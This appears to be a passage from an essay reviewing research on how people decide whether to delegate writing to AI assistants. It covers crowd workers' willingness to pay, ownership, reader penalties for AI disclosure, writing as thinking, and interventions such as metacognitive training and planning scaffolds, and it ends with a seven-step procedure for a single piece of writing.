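People's reasons for keeping work are easier to study when they have to give something up to keep it. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured the monetary value of AI help by offering 379 American crowd workers a choice between two jobs. Both jobs were to write an argumentative essay or a story of 200 to 250 words. One paid $3 for writing without AI. The other paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 and included help from a version of ChatGPT that later models have long surpassed.

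Li and colleagues estimated how much pay people would give up to write with ChatGPT's help. For some people, ChatGPT would only edit what they wrote. For the others, it would write a first draft, which they could revise, replace or combine with their own text. If people were equally likely to choose writing alone for $3 or writing with ChatGPT for $2.15, they valued the help at 85 cents.

| | AI editing | AI drafting |
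|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $0.10 | $0.85 |
| Essays | $0.17 | $0.45 |
| – less confident writers | $0.26 | $0.68 |
| – more confident writers | $0.08 | $0.17 |
| Stories | $0.06 | $1.24 |
| – less confident writers | $0.43 | $1.36 |
| – more confident writers | −$0.36 | $1.01 |

The negative figure means that confident story writers would have wanted an extra 36 cents to accept editing. Confident writers valued every kind of help less, which fits the idea that people hand over what they doubt they can do. This would be under-reliance only if their confidence was unjustified, and Li and colleagues didn't report whether the confident writers wrote better.

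The time saved also doesn't seem to explain the full 85 cents. Li and colleagues estimated that an average person would take 13.7 minutes to write alone and 11.3 minutes with AI drafting. The 2.4 minutes saved were worth about 53 cents at the rate of pay for writing alone. People may have wanted an easier job or a better chance of the $2 bonus for top-rated articles. They may also have expected to save more time than they did, like the participants in Yu and colleagues' studies.

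After writing, people who had AI drafts reported feeling less ownership of their essays and stories than people who wrote alone. They also enjoyed writing the essays less, took less pride in them, found them less distinctive and felt less able to express themselves. They were not detectably less satisfied with the process than people who wrote alone, but for essays they were less satisfied than people who had AI editing. People with AI drafts were also less willing to take responsibility if readers criticised their text as misleading.

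Drafting help saved time and mental effort on essays, but not detectably on stories. Both kinds of help reduced grammar and spelling mistakes, and neither detectably changed the texts' coherence. Texts on the same topic were more alike when AI had written the first draft. The people compared had all chosen how to work, so some of these differences may have existed beforehand, although Li and colleagues adjusted for confidence, pay and familiarity with ChatGPT.

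Editing had few of these drawbacks, yet people valued it at only 10 cents. They would give up the most money for help with drafting, even though it made them feel less ownership. Crowd workers writing for $3 may well have cared more about finishing the job than about whose words they submitted. That would also explain why they offered nearly three times as much for help with a story as for help with an essay, whereas Lubars and Tan's respondents preferred to keep creative tasks. Inventing a story around the line "We're just too different" is creative work, but these people had not chosen it for its own sake.

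### Keeping what interests them

*Beyond Tools* (Kim, Choe et al., 2025) reports interviews with seven heavy users of language models, who used them for both work and private decisions. They fully handed over tasks they considered not worth their mental effort and accepted the results without further checking. They kept tasks that interested them, even when these looked much like the ones they handed over. One let AI plan his travel but insisted on choosing his own laptop because he liked electronics. A doctoral student gave AI his course assignments and administrative work to save his energy for research. He had a system for ranking tasks and knowingly accepted lower quality on the less important ones.

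Lubars and Tan's framework lists motivation as a reason to keep a task, but the interviews show how personal it can be. Two students in the same laboratory could reasonably divide their work with AI in opposite ways. A person's priorities also don't settle whether delegating is wise. If the doctoral student's assignments taught something he would need for his research, he was giving up more than he thought.

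Doubts about quality also affected what people kept. Several interviewees found AI's output too general and uniform for work that needed creativity or depth, such as writing a CV or developing research ideas. One avoided AI's influence on such tasks, while another had it ask questions before he began. Kim and colleagues chose these seven from 78 people because they used AI so widely, so we can learn little from the interviews about people who keep most of their work. The interviews were also mainly about everyday decisions rather than writing.

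Some people do their own writing on principle. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* identifies a group, about 13% of the students, who declined to use AI for ethical rather than practical reasons. Showing them how well a model writes would not answer their objection. In the same study, students who used AI selectively and critically scored lowest on outcomes, but the questions were about what they had achieved by using AI, so a student who wrote an excellent essay with little help would score badly.

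### Voice, ownership and the reader

Many novelists, journalists and scholars write partly to produce a text that sounds like them. Crowd workers' prices are little guide to how much these writers would give up for that. Li and colleagues cite research by Biermann and colleagues in which writers worried that an AI-led process would reduce their control, autonomy and ownership. Such worries can be justified. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who relied heavily on a model thought their essays were much less in their own voice.

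Writers may also keep work because they enjoy it. *Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026), an economist's defence of delegating some academic writing, counts this enjoyment as a legitimate reason not to delegate. It cites four experiments by Wu and colleagues, with 3,562 participants, in which people performed better with AI but felt less motivated and more bored when they went back to working without it. The experiment that introduced the term "metacognitive laziness" found no such loss of motivation, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

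A writer who doesn't mind losing ownership may still care how readers react. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments in which 27,491 people judged creative writing. People rated the same text lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and the writing as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

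A penalty of that size is a reason to keep some work but not all of it. If readers would give a writer's own story 60 points out of 100, an AI version would need to score about 64 without disclosure to match it once readers are told about the AI. A weak writer might gain more than those four points from using AI, but a good writer might not. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and readers' tolerance may have changed since.

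Readers' reactions also depend on the kind of text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews studies in which readers trusted a writer less after AI use was disclosed, even though the text was just as good. In other studies it reviews, people rated AI text as equal or better, especially where they valued efficiency and accuracy. David's client might object to an apology written by AI but not to an AI summary of delivery dates.

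The penalty applies only if readers find out, and writers and readers disagree about whether readers should be told. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) asked people about imagined cases and found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When the use of AI was less intentional, readers saw more need to disclose it, while writers saw less. A writer who expects nobody to mind may therefore be misjudging readers and using AI too much as a result.

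### Is producing prose part of thinking?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, object to delegating prose because, they argue, writing is often how people discover what they think. On this view, writers usually find out what they mean by choosing the right words and building the right sentence, especially in subjects such as philosophy and law, where precision matters most.

An employee writing to a client might begin, "The delay was caused by", and realise that they don't know the cause. They ask a colleague and learn that their own firm was at fault, which changes what the email should offer. An AI might have completed the sentence with a plausible cause, and the employee might never have noticed that they didn't know the real one.

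Sparrow and Flenady accept that people who already know what they want to say can check whether an AI's text expresses it, and that people who learned to write before AI can sometimes tell when it goes wrong. They worry about students who learn only to prompt. Such students may never form a thought precisely enough to know whether the AI has expressed it or substituted another. They may then accept the AI's argument as their own and learn less about how to construct one.

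Fourie agrees that writing can help to form thought, but denies that every part of writing does. Writing includes several tasks, such as making a vague idea explicit, producing alternative versions, criticising them, choosing between them and putting settled content into grammatical sentences. Fourie would often delegate the last task. Putting the problem into words for the first time is different, because it builds the judgement a writer will need next time. Fourie therefore recommends that writers set down their own question, main claim, evidence and doubts before asking AI for prose.

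A simple formula shows what a writer could gain from cheaper drafting:

Versions a writer can test = time available ÷ (time to draft one + time to check it)

A historian with 40 hours to work out an argument can test five versions if each takes seven hours to draft and one to check. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, the historian can test 20. Even if drafting took no time, the limit would be 40, because somebody still has to check each version against the evidence.

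The formula treats drafting and checking as separate activities, but the critics doubt that they are. If the historian discovers a draft's flaws by writing it, an hour spent checking an AI's draft won't replace seven hours of writing one. Fourie concedes that the formula works better for describing a standard method than for making an original argument from uncertain evidence.

Insisting that people write everything themselves also has a drawback. Fourie describes a researcher who takes three hours to write a page of English that would take a native speaker one. If the researcher has already worked out the argument, the extra hours may add little to it. Fourie also cites a survey by Amano and colleagues. Among researchers with only one publication in English, those from countries with lower English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report that a journal had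 rejected their work because of its language. For such a researcher, refusing help with the language could be under-reliance, even though writing matters to thought.

Both sides can point to some evidence. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 56 school experiments in which writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations. This supports the view that writing helps people to think, but it doesn't separate the effect of choosing the exact words from the effects of planning, revising or getting feedback. Fourie also cites an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote with an AI that suggested text favouring one side of a public question. The opinions of those who used the AI ended up about 0.4 points closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Most of the AI users thought the suggestions were balanced,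 and warning them about the bias made no measurable difference. The experiment doesn't show whether writing their own account first would have prevented the shift.

Sparrow and Flenady agree with Fourie more than their papers' titles suggest. They all think that a writer should form a thought before an AI expresses it. They disagree about whether writing rough notes is enough to form the thought, or whether the writer must also find the exact words.

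Fourie proposes comparing writers who receive an AI draft first with writers who get AI help only after their own attempt. Fourie's case for attempting the work first would largely fail if both groups later wrote equally well without AI and those who saw the draft first kept no closer to its framing of the problem. But this comparison wouldn't settle the dispute with Sparrow and Flenady, because both groups end up with AI prose. Researchers would also need a third group that writes every sentence unaided.

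After several weeks, everyone would work on a new problem without AI, and judges who didn't know which group each writer was in would assess the arguments, not the polish. If writers who had made rough notes and then used AI did as well as those who had written every sentence, that would support Fourie's distinction between forming a thought and wording it. If they did worse, finding the exact words would seem to matter, as Sparrow and Flenady argue. The researchers could also insert a slightly different claim into each writer's finished text and ask the writer whether it still said what they meant. They would need to test students and experienced writers separately, because a historian with thirty years of practice might notice a change that a first-year student would miss.

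## What helps people decide better?

Employees who underrate their own writing, those who overrate the AI, and those who judge both correctly but don't feel like reading its draft each need different help. Researchers have tried to correct these faults separately, often in studies that used memory tasks or arithmetic instead of writing.

### Predicting one's own performance

One way to correct people's opinion of their own ability is to have them predict how well they will do and then show them the result. Engeler and Gilbert tried this with the reminder task. Their 116 participants did nine practice rounds, five from memory and four with reminders, before choosing between the two methods. Half predicted their accuracy before each round, then saw their actual accuracy and whether they had guessed too high or too low.

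The training corrected people's beliefs about their memory. On average, untrained people underestimated their memory by 14.6 percentage points and trained people by only 0.8. A difference between the groups remained at the end of the half-hour session. But trained people still switched to reminders too early, by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.16 for untrained people.

A rough calculation from the group averages shows that the training had little effect on people's choices. Based on what people believed about their own accuracy, the untrained group should have switched to reminders at about 3.9 points and the trained group at about 5.9. Both groups switched at a little over 4, which roughly fits the untrained group's low opinion of their memory but not the trained group's higher one.

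Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tried again with 164 people and only five practice rounds, all done from memory. Trained people again judged their memory more accurately after practice. This time they also chose better, switching to reminders 0.81 points too early, compared with 1.60 points for untrained people.

Two changes may explain the different result. Everyone in the 2020 study earned a flat $7.50, whereas people in the new one earned £2.75, plus £1 if they scored in the top half. The bonus may have made people more willing to put up with the effort of remembering, as payment seems to have done in Sachdeva and Gilbert's experiment. Ngai and Gilbert think the bonus mattered, but everyone in their study could earn it, so testing this would require offering it to only half of the trained people and half of the untrained. They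 also redesigned the task to record 16 choices per person instead of nine, which should make an effect easier to detect.

The results of their second experiment, with 416 people in four groups, were less clear. Training made no detectable difference to average errors, which they had registered in advance as their main measures. People with the full training switched 1.13 points too early on average, and people with none switched 0.79 points too early. Averages can hide an improvement, though, because switching too early and switching too late cancel out, as Ana's errors did. So Ngai and Gilbert also looked at the size of each person's error, ignoring its direction.

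| Training | Error in judging own memory (percentage points) | Distance from best switching point (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 2.42 |
| Predictions only | 28.2 | 2.29 |
| Predictions and actual scores | 17.5 | 1.86 |
| The same, plus whether the guess was too high or too low | 19.4 | 1.99 |

By this measure, predicting helped only when people also saw their scores, and telling them which way they had erred added nothing. The improvement in choices was small, and this analysis is weaker evidence than the first experiment because Ngai and Gilbert hadn't registered it beforehand.

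The training took only a few minutes, but people made their choices straight afterwards, in the same task. Nobody tested them a week later or on a different task. Everyday feedback also arrives much more slowly. At the end of the second experiment, people tried to recall how confident they had been at the start, and their answers had shifted towards their actual performance. An employee who hears in March that a January email annoyed the client may wrongly remember having doubted it, and so learn nothing about their own judgement.

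### Knowing what the model is good at

Biswas and colleagues found that people learn too slowly from watching an AI succeed and fail. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes telling users, before they hand over a task, how models have done on similar ones.

The information comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Gu used a program to sort the prompts into 30 types by meaning, then calculated two figures:

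Win rate of a model on a type of task = comparisons it won ÷ comparisons it took part in

Tie rate of a type of task = ties ÷ all comparisons of that type

The system would show the user what type of task a request seems to be, and the user could correct this. It would then choose the model with the highest win rate for that type and explain the choice. If the tie rate was above a set limit, the system would treat the task as risky and take a precaution, such as asking the user a question or having a second model check the work.

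Gu found that knowing the type of task made it easier to predict which model people had voted for and how difficult a prompt was. This supports the idea that a single overall score for a model leaves out useful information. But no users saw the cues, so the study can't show whether they would improve anyone's decisions.

They may not, at least in this form. A win rate compares models with one another, but the employee needs to know whether the model would write a better email to this client than they would. The best of several models may still be worse than the employee. A tie is also an odd sign of risk, because people may call a tie when both answers are excellent. Gu acknowledges that the tie rate measures disagreement or ambiguity more than difficulty, and that a high win rate could encourage over-reliance.

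A more useful cue would show how often people in similar jobs were able to send the model's emails with little or no editing. It would need updating with each new model. But better information about an AI doesn't always change how people use it, though it did help the estate agents who saw how an AI priced apartments.

### Planning before the AI writes

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* reports an experiment that tested whether people who had already decided to use an AI would get more out of it if the software made them plan first. The 297 participants, all in the United States, each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a company on how to introduce hybrid work for a major client.

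For the first brief, about half of the participants had a "scaffold", a set of panels that appeared after they typed their request. The first panel had questions about the message, who would read it, what the reader should do as a result, and how deep the brief should go. The second offered ways to analyse the problem, structures for the text and points to consider, generated for that request. The AI used these choices to write the draft. The other participants had the same chat window and editor without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

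| | First brief, with scaffold | First brief, without | Second brief, after scaffold | Second brief, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Remembered the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The scaffold improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, according to GPT-5.4, which marked all the briefs without their formatting. People who marked 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage of 0.44 points. They saw the original formatting, and briefs written with the scaffold had more headings, so presentation may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.4's marks agreed only moderately with the human marks.

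Some of the benefit carried over to the second brief. People who had used the scaffold wrote slightly better briefs than the others (by 0.07 points according to GPT-5.4 and 0.43 according to the human markers) in the same amount of time. Their prompts also stated goals more clearly and divided the work into more definite parts. This is evidence that people can pick up a habit of planning, but they wrote the second brief in the same session, so it doesn't show whether they keep the habit.

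The memory result is the most striking, but it is also the least secure. Only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers asked only what each brief had been about, accepting either topic for either brief. Fewer than half of the people without the scaffold could answer, which suggests that some had paid little attention. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their prompt, even though the five best briefs on each topic would earn £20 each. Having used the scaffold made little difference (37%, against 44% without it).

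People who had the scaffold found the AI less helpful and felt less in control of it. The researchers call the scaffold "productive friction" and worry that people will turn such help off if they can. Turning it off may be reasonable, since it added 11 minutes to a 16-minute job, and whether the better brief was worth the extra time depends on who would read it. The experiment shows that planning helps people delegate somewhat better, but not that it helps them decide whether to delegate, since everyone was using the AI.

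### Feedback on how one uses the AI

Maier and colleagues focused on how people repeatedly decide, during a task, how much of the next step to hand over. They had 704 British adults practise fractions on ten problems and then solve six more without help. While practising, most could use an assistant based on GPT-OSS-120B that gave hints unless they explicitly asked for an answer.

After each practice problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had just used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. The feedback didn't tell them to use the AI less. Others earned more points for using less help. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked only for guidance or used no AI, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.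 The points weren't worth any money. A fourth group with AI received both the feedback and the points.

| | Practice problems where people asked for the answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people who got feedback asked for fewer answers and did better on the test. Both results are borderline. They were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had registered, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores includes zero. People who got feedback also did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so feedback may have prevented a small loss from using AI, but it didn't make practising with AI better than practising without it. Even that loss is uncertain, because the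 groups with AI only and with no AI didn't differ detectably.

The feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for several answers in a row. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it. But after taking one answer, people with feedback took the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback didn't detectably improve the calibration or resolution of people's judgements of themselves. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it changed people's control without measurably improving their monitoring, the reverse of what Engeler and Gilbert's training did.

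The points system made people use the assistant less for everything, perhaps including the hints that could have taught them something. Ngai and Gilbert's bonus, by contrast, went to people who chose well, whichever method they chose. Praising staff simply for using less AI would have the same flaw as the points system.

Feedback seems to have added little mental effort. People who received it rated the practice at 7.2 out of 9 for effort, compared with 7.8 for people who had the reward. But the test came straight after the practice, so the study doesn't show whether people kept the skill or the habit. It's also unclear what such feedback would look like for an email. "You asked for a complete draft" would be a useful warning to someone who wants to learn, but not to someone who only wants to get the email done.

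### Making answers easier to check or harder to accept

Designers can make it easier for people to act on their judgement instead of trying to correct it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to verify. This helps make sense of the mixed results for explanations from language models. An employee checking a delivery date can confirm it in seconds from a link to the contract, but three paragraphs on why the date is right add reading without making the date easier to check.

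The opposite approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts people, for instance by making them give their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates current language models, found that such interruptions can reduce over-reliance but that people disliked them. A 2026 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, cited in the study of metacognitive scaffolds, found a similar problem with plans that an AI made for writing tasks. The interruption that reduced over-reliance most wasn't the one people found most helpful.

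People's dislike of a method matters less when an employer or a teacher can require it. A writer working alone can click past any interruption, so the method has to be tolerable as well as effective. Welzel and Vincent's editor is gentler because it shows how closely a text matches the AI's without stopping anyone from copying.

### Limiting when and how much people can use AI

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* tested the stricter measure of rationing AI. Christenson and colleagues asked 24 students at the University of Minnesota to write at least 300 words on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over ones likely to lead to jobs. Eight had no AI, eight had unlimited prompts to a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight could send the same chatbot only three prompts and got answers of up to 100 words.

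| | No AI | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Minutes spent | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting access to AI instead of banning it may preserve students' sense of authorship while keeping some of the benefits. The essays were about equally good in all three groups, so it is unclear which benefits would remain. The difference in authorship comes from three students and could easily be chance. Most students with unlimited access also said they were unsure, and only the limited group had anyone known to refuse outright.

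Besides limiting prompts and words, the researchers also told the limited chatbot to give only general guidance and to encourage students to develop their own ideas. A student who can't get a usable paragraph from the chatbot will feel that the essay is their own, however many prompts they have. Students with three prompts did use more of them on major revisions (35%) than on minor ones (20%), which would make sense if having so few made them choose carefully. But with eight people in each group, the study is more useful as a pilot for a larger one than as a reason to adopt a limit.

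The evidence on the timing of AI access is much better. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 393 people received a set of conflicting documents of varying reliability. Each person had to make a decision about a civic problem and justify it in an essay. They had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a language model for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

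With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, people who started alone did better, whether or not they got the model later. The extra time greatly improved the essays of those who started alone but did little for those who had the model from the start. With 30 minutes, people who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents.

People probably wouldn't have noticed this themselves, because the groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same. The marks mainly reflected the arguments people drew from the documents, so the result applies best to writing where the hard part is working out what to say, rather than to something like an email confirming a meeting.

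### A procedure for one piece of writing

These findings suggest steps for the employee whose project is late, or anyone else with one piece of writing to do. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

1. **Write down what the text is for.** If the aim is to learn, write the first version yourself. Among Maier and colleagues' participants, those who asked for more complete answers did worse on the later test. If the aim is to sound like yourself, ask for advice instead of a draft. In *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it*, students who had ChatGPT write the whole essay felt less ownership of it, while those who used it only to plan or review felt about as much as students who didn't use it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* adds that essays by people who only took advice stayed closer to human writing than those by heavy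 users. The support is moderate, because in all three studies people chose how to use the AI and may have differed to begin with.

2. **Write down your guesses.** How good would your own version be, how good would the AI's be, and how long would each take, including the prompting and checking? Writing them down matters because people misremember how confident they were. The guess about time deserves the most suspicion, since people in Yu and colleagues' study took twice as long with AI as others had predicted. None of the remedies in this section tried to correct that error.

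3. **Judge the AI by recent work of the same kind.** One good poem says little about how a model will handle an angry client, and a bad email from last year's model says little about this year's. The support is weak. Experiments show that people generalise badly and revise their beliefs too slowly, but Gu didn't test on users the cues meant to help them.

4. **If there is time, start alone. If there isn't, start with the AI.** This is the best-supported step, because Zhi and colleagues assigned people to each arrangement at random. It applies when the writer has something to work out, such as whose fault the delay was. Ten minutes of notes may be enough, but their experiment didn't test notes.

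5. **Before asking for a draft, state who will read it, what they should do and what it must not say.** For the late project, the last part would include "don't offer a discount". The scaffold experiment supports planning the request, though its panels suggested options and nobody tested whether a plain list works as well. The extra time makes this a poor use of effort for a routine message.

6. **Choose what to check before reading the draft.** Begin with the facts the AI had no way of knowing, and open the contract for the delivery date. The support is weak. Doctors sent patients faulty drafts that they could have corrected, which shows that people miss errors in fluent text, but no study here tested whether a list made in advance would have caught them.

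7. **Afterwards, compare the result with the guesses.** In Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment, predictions helped only people who also saw their scores. An email has no score, so the employee could note how long it took and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the guesses to rate it. Whether this improves anyone's later decisions about writing is an extrapolation from coloured circles.

No experiment has tested these seven steps together. Going through all of them would take too long for most emails, so for messages that come up every week, it makes more sense to go through them once, set a rule for that kind of message, and reconsider the rule when the model changes.
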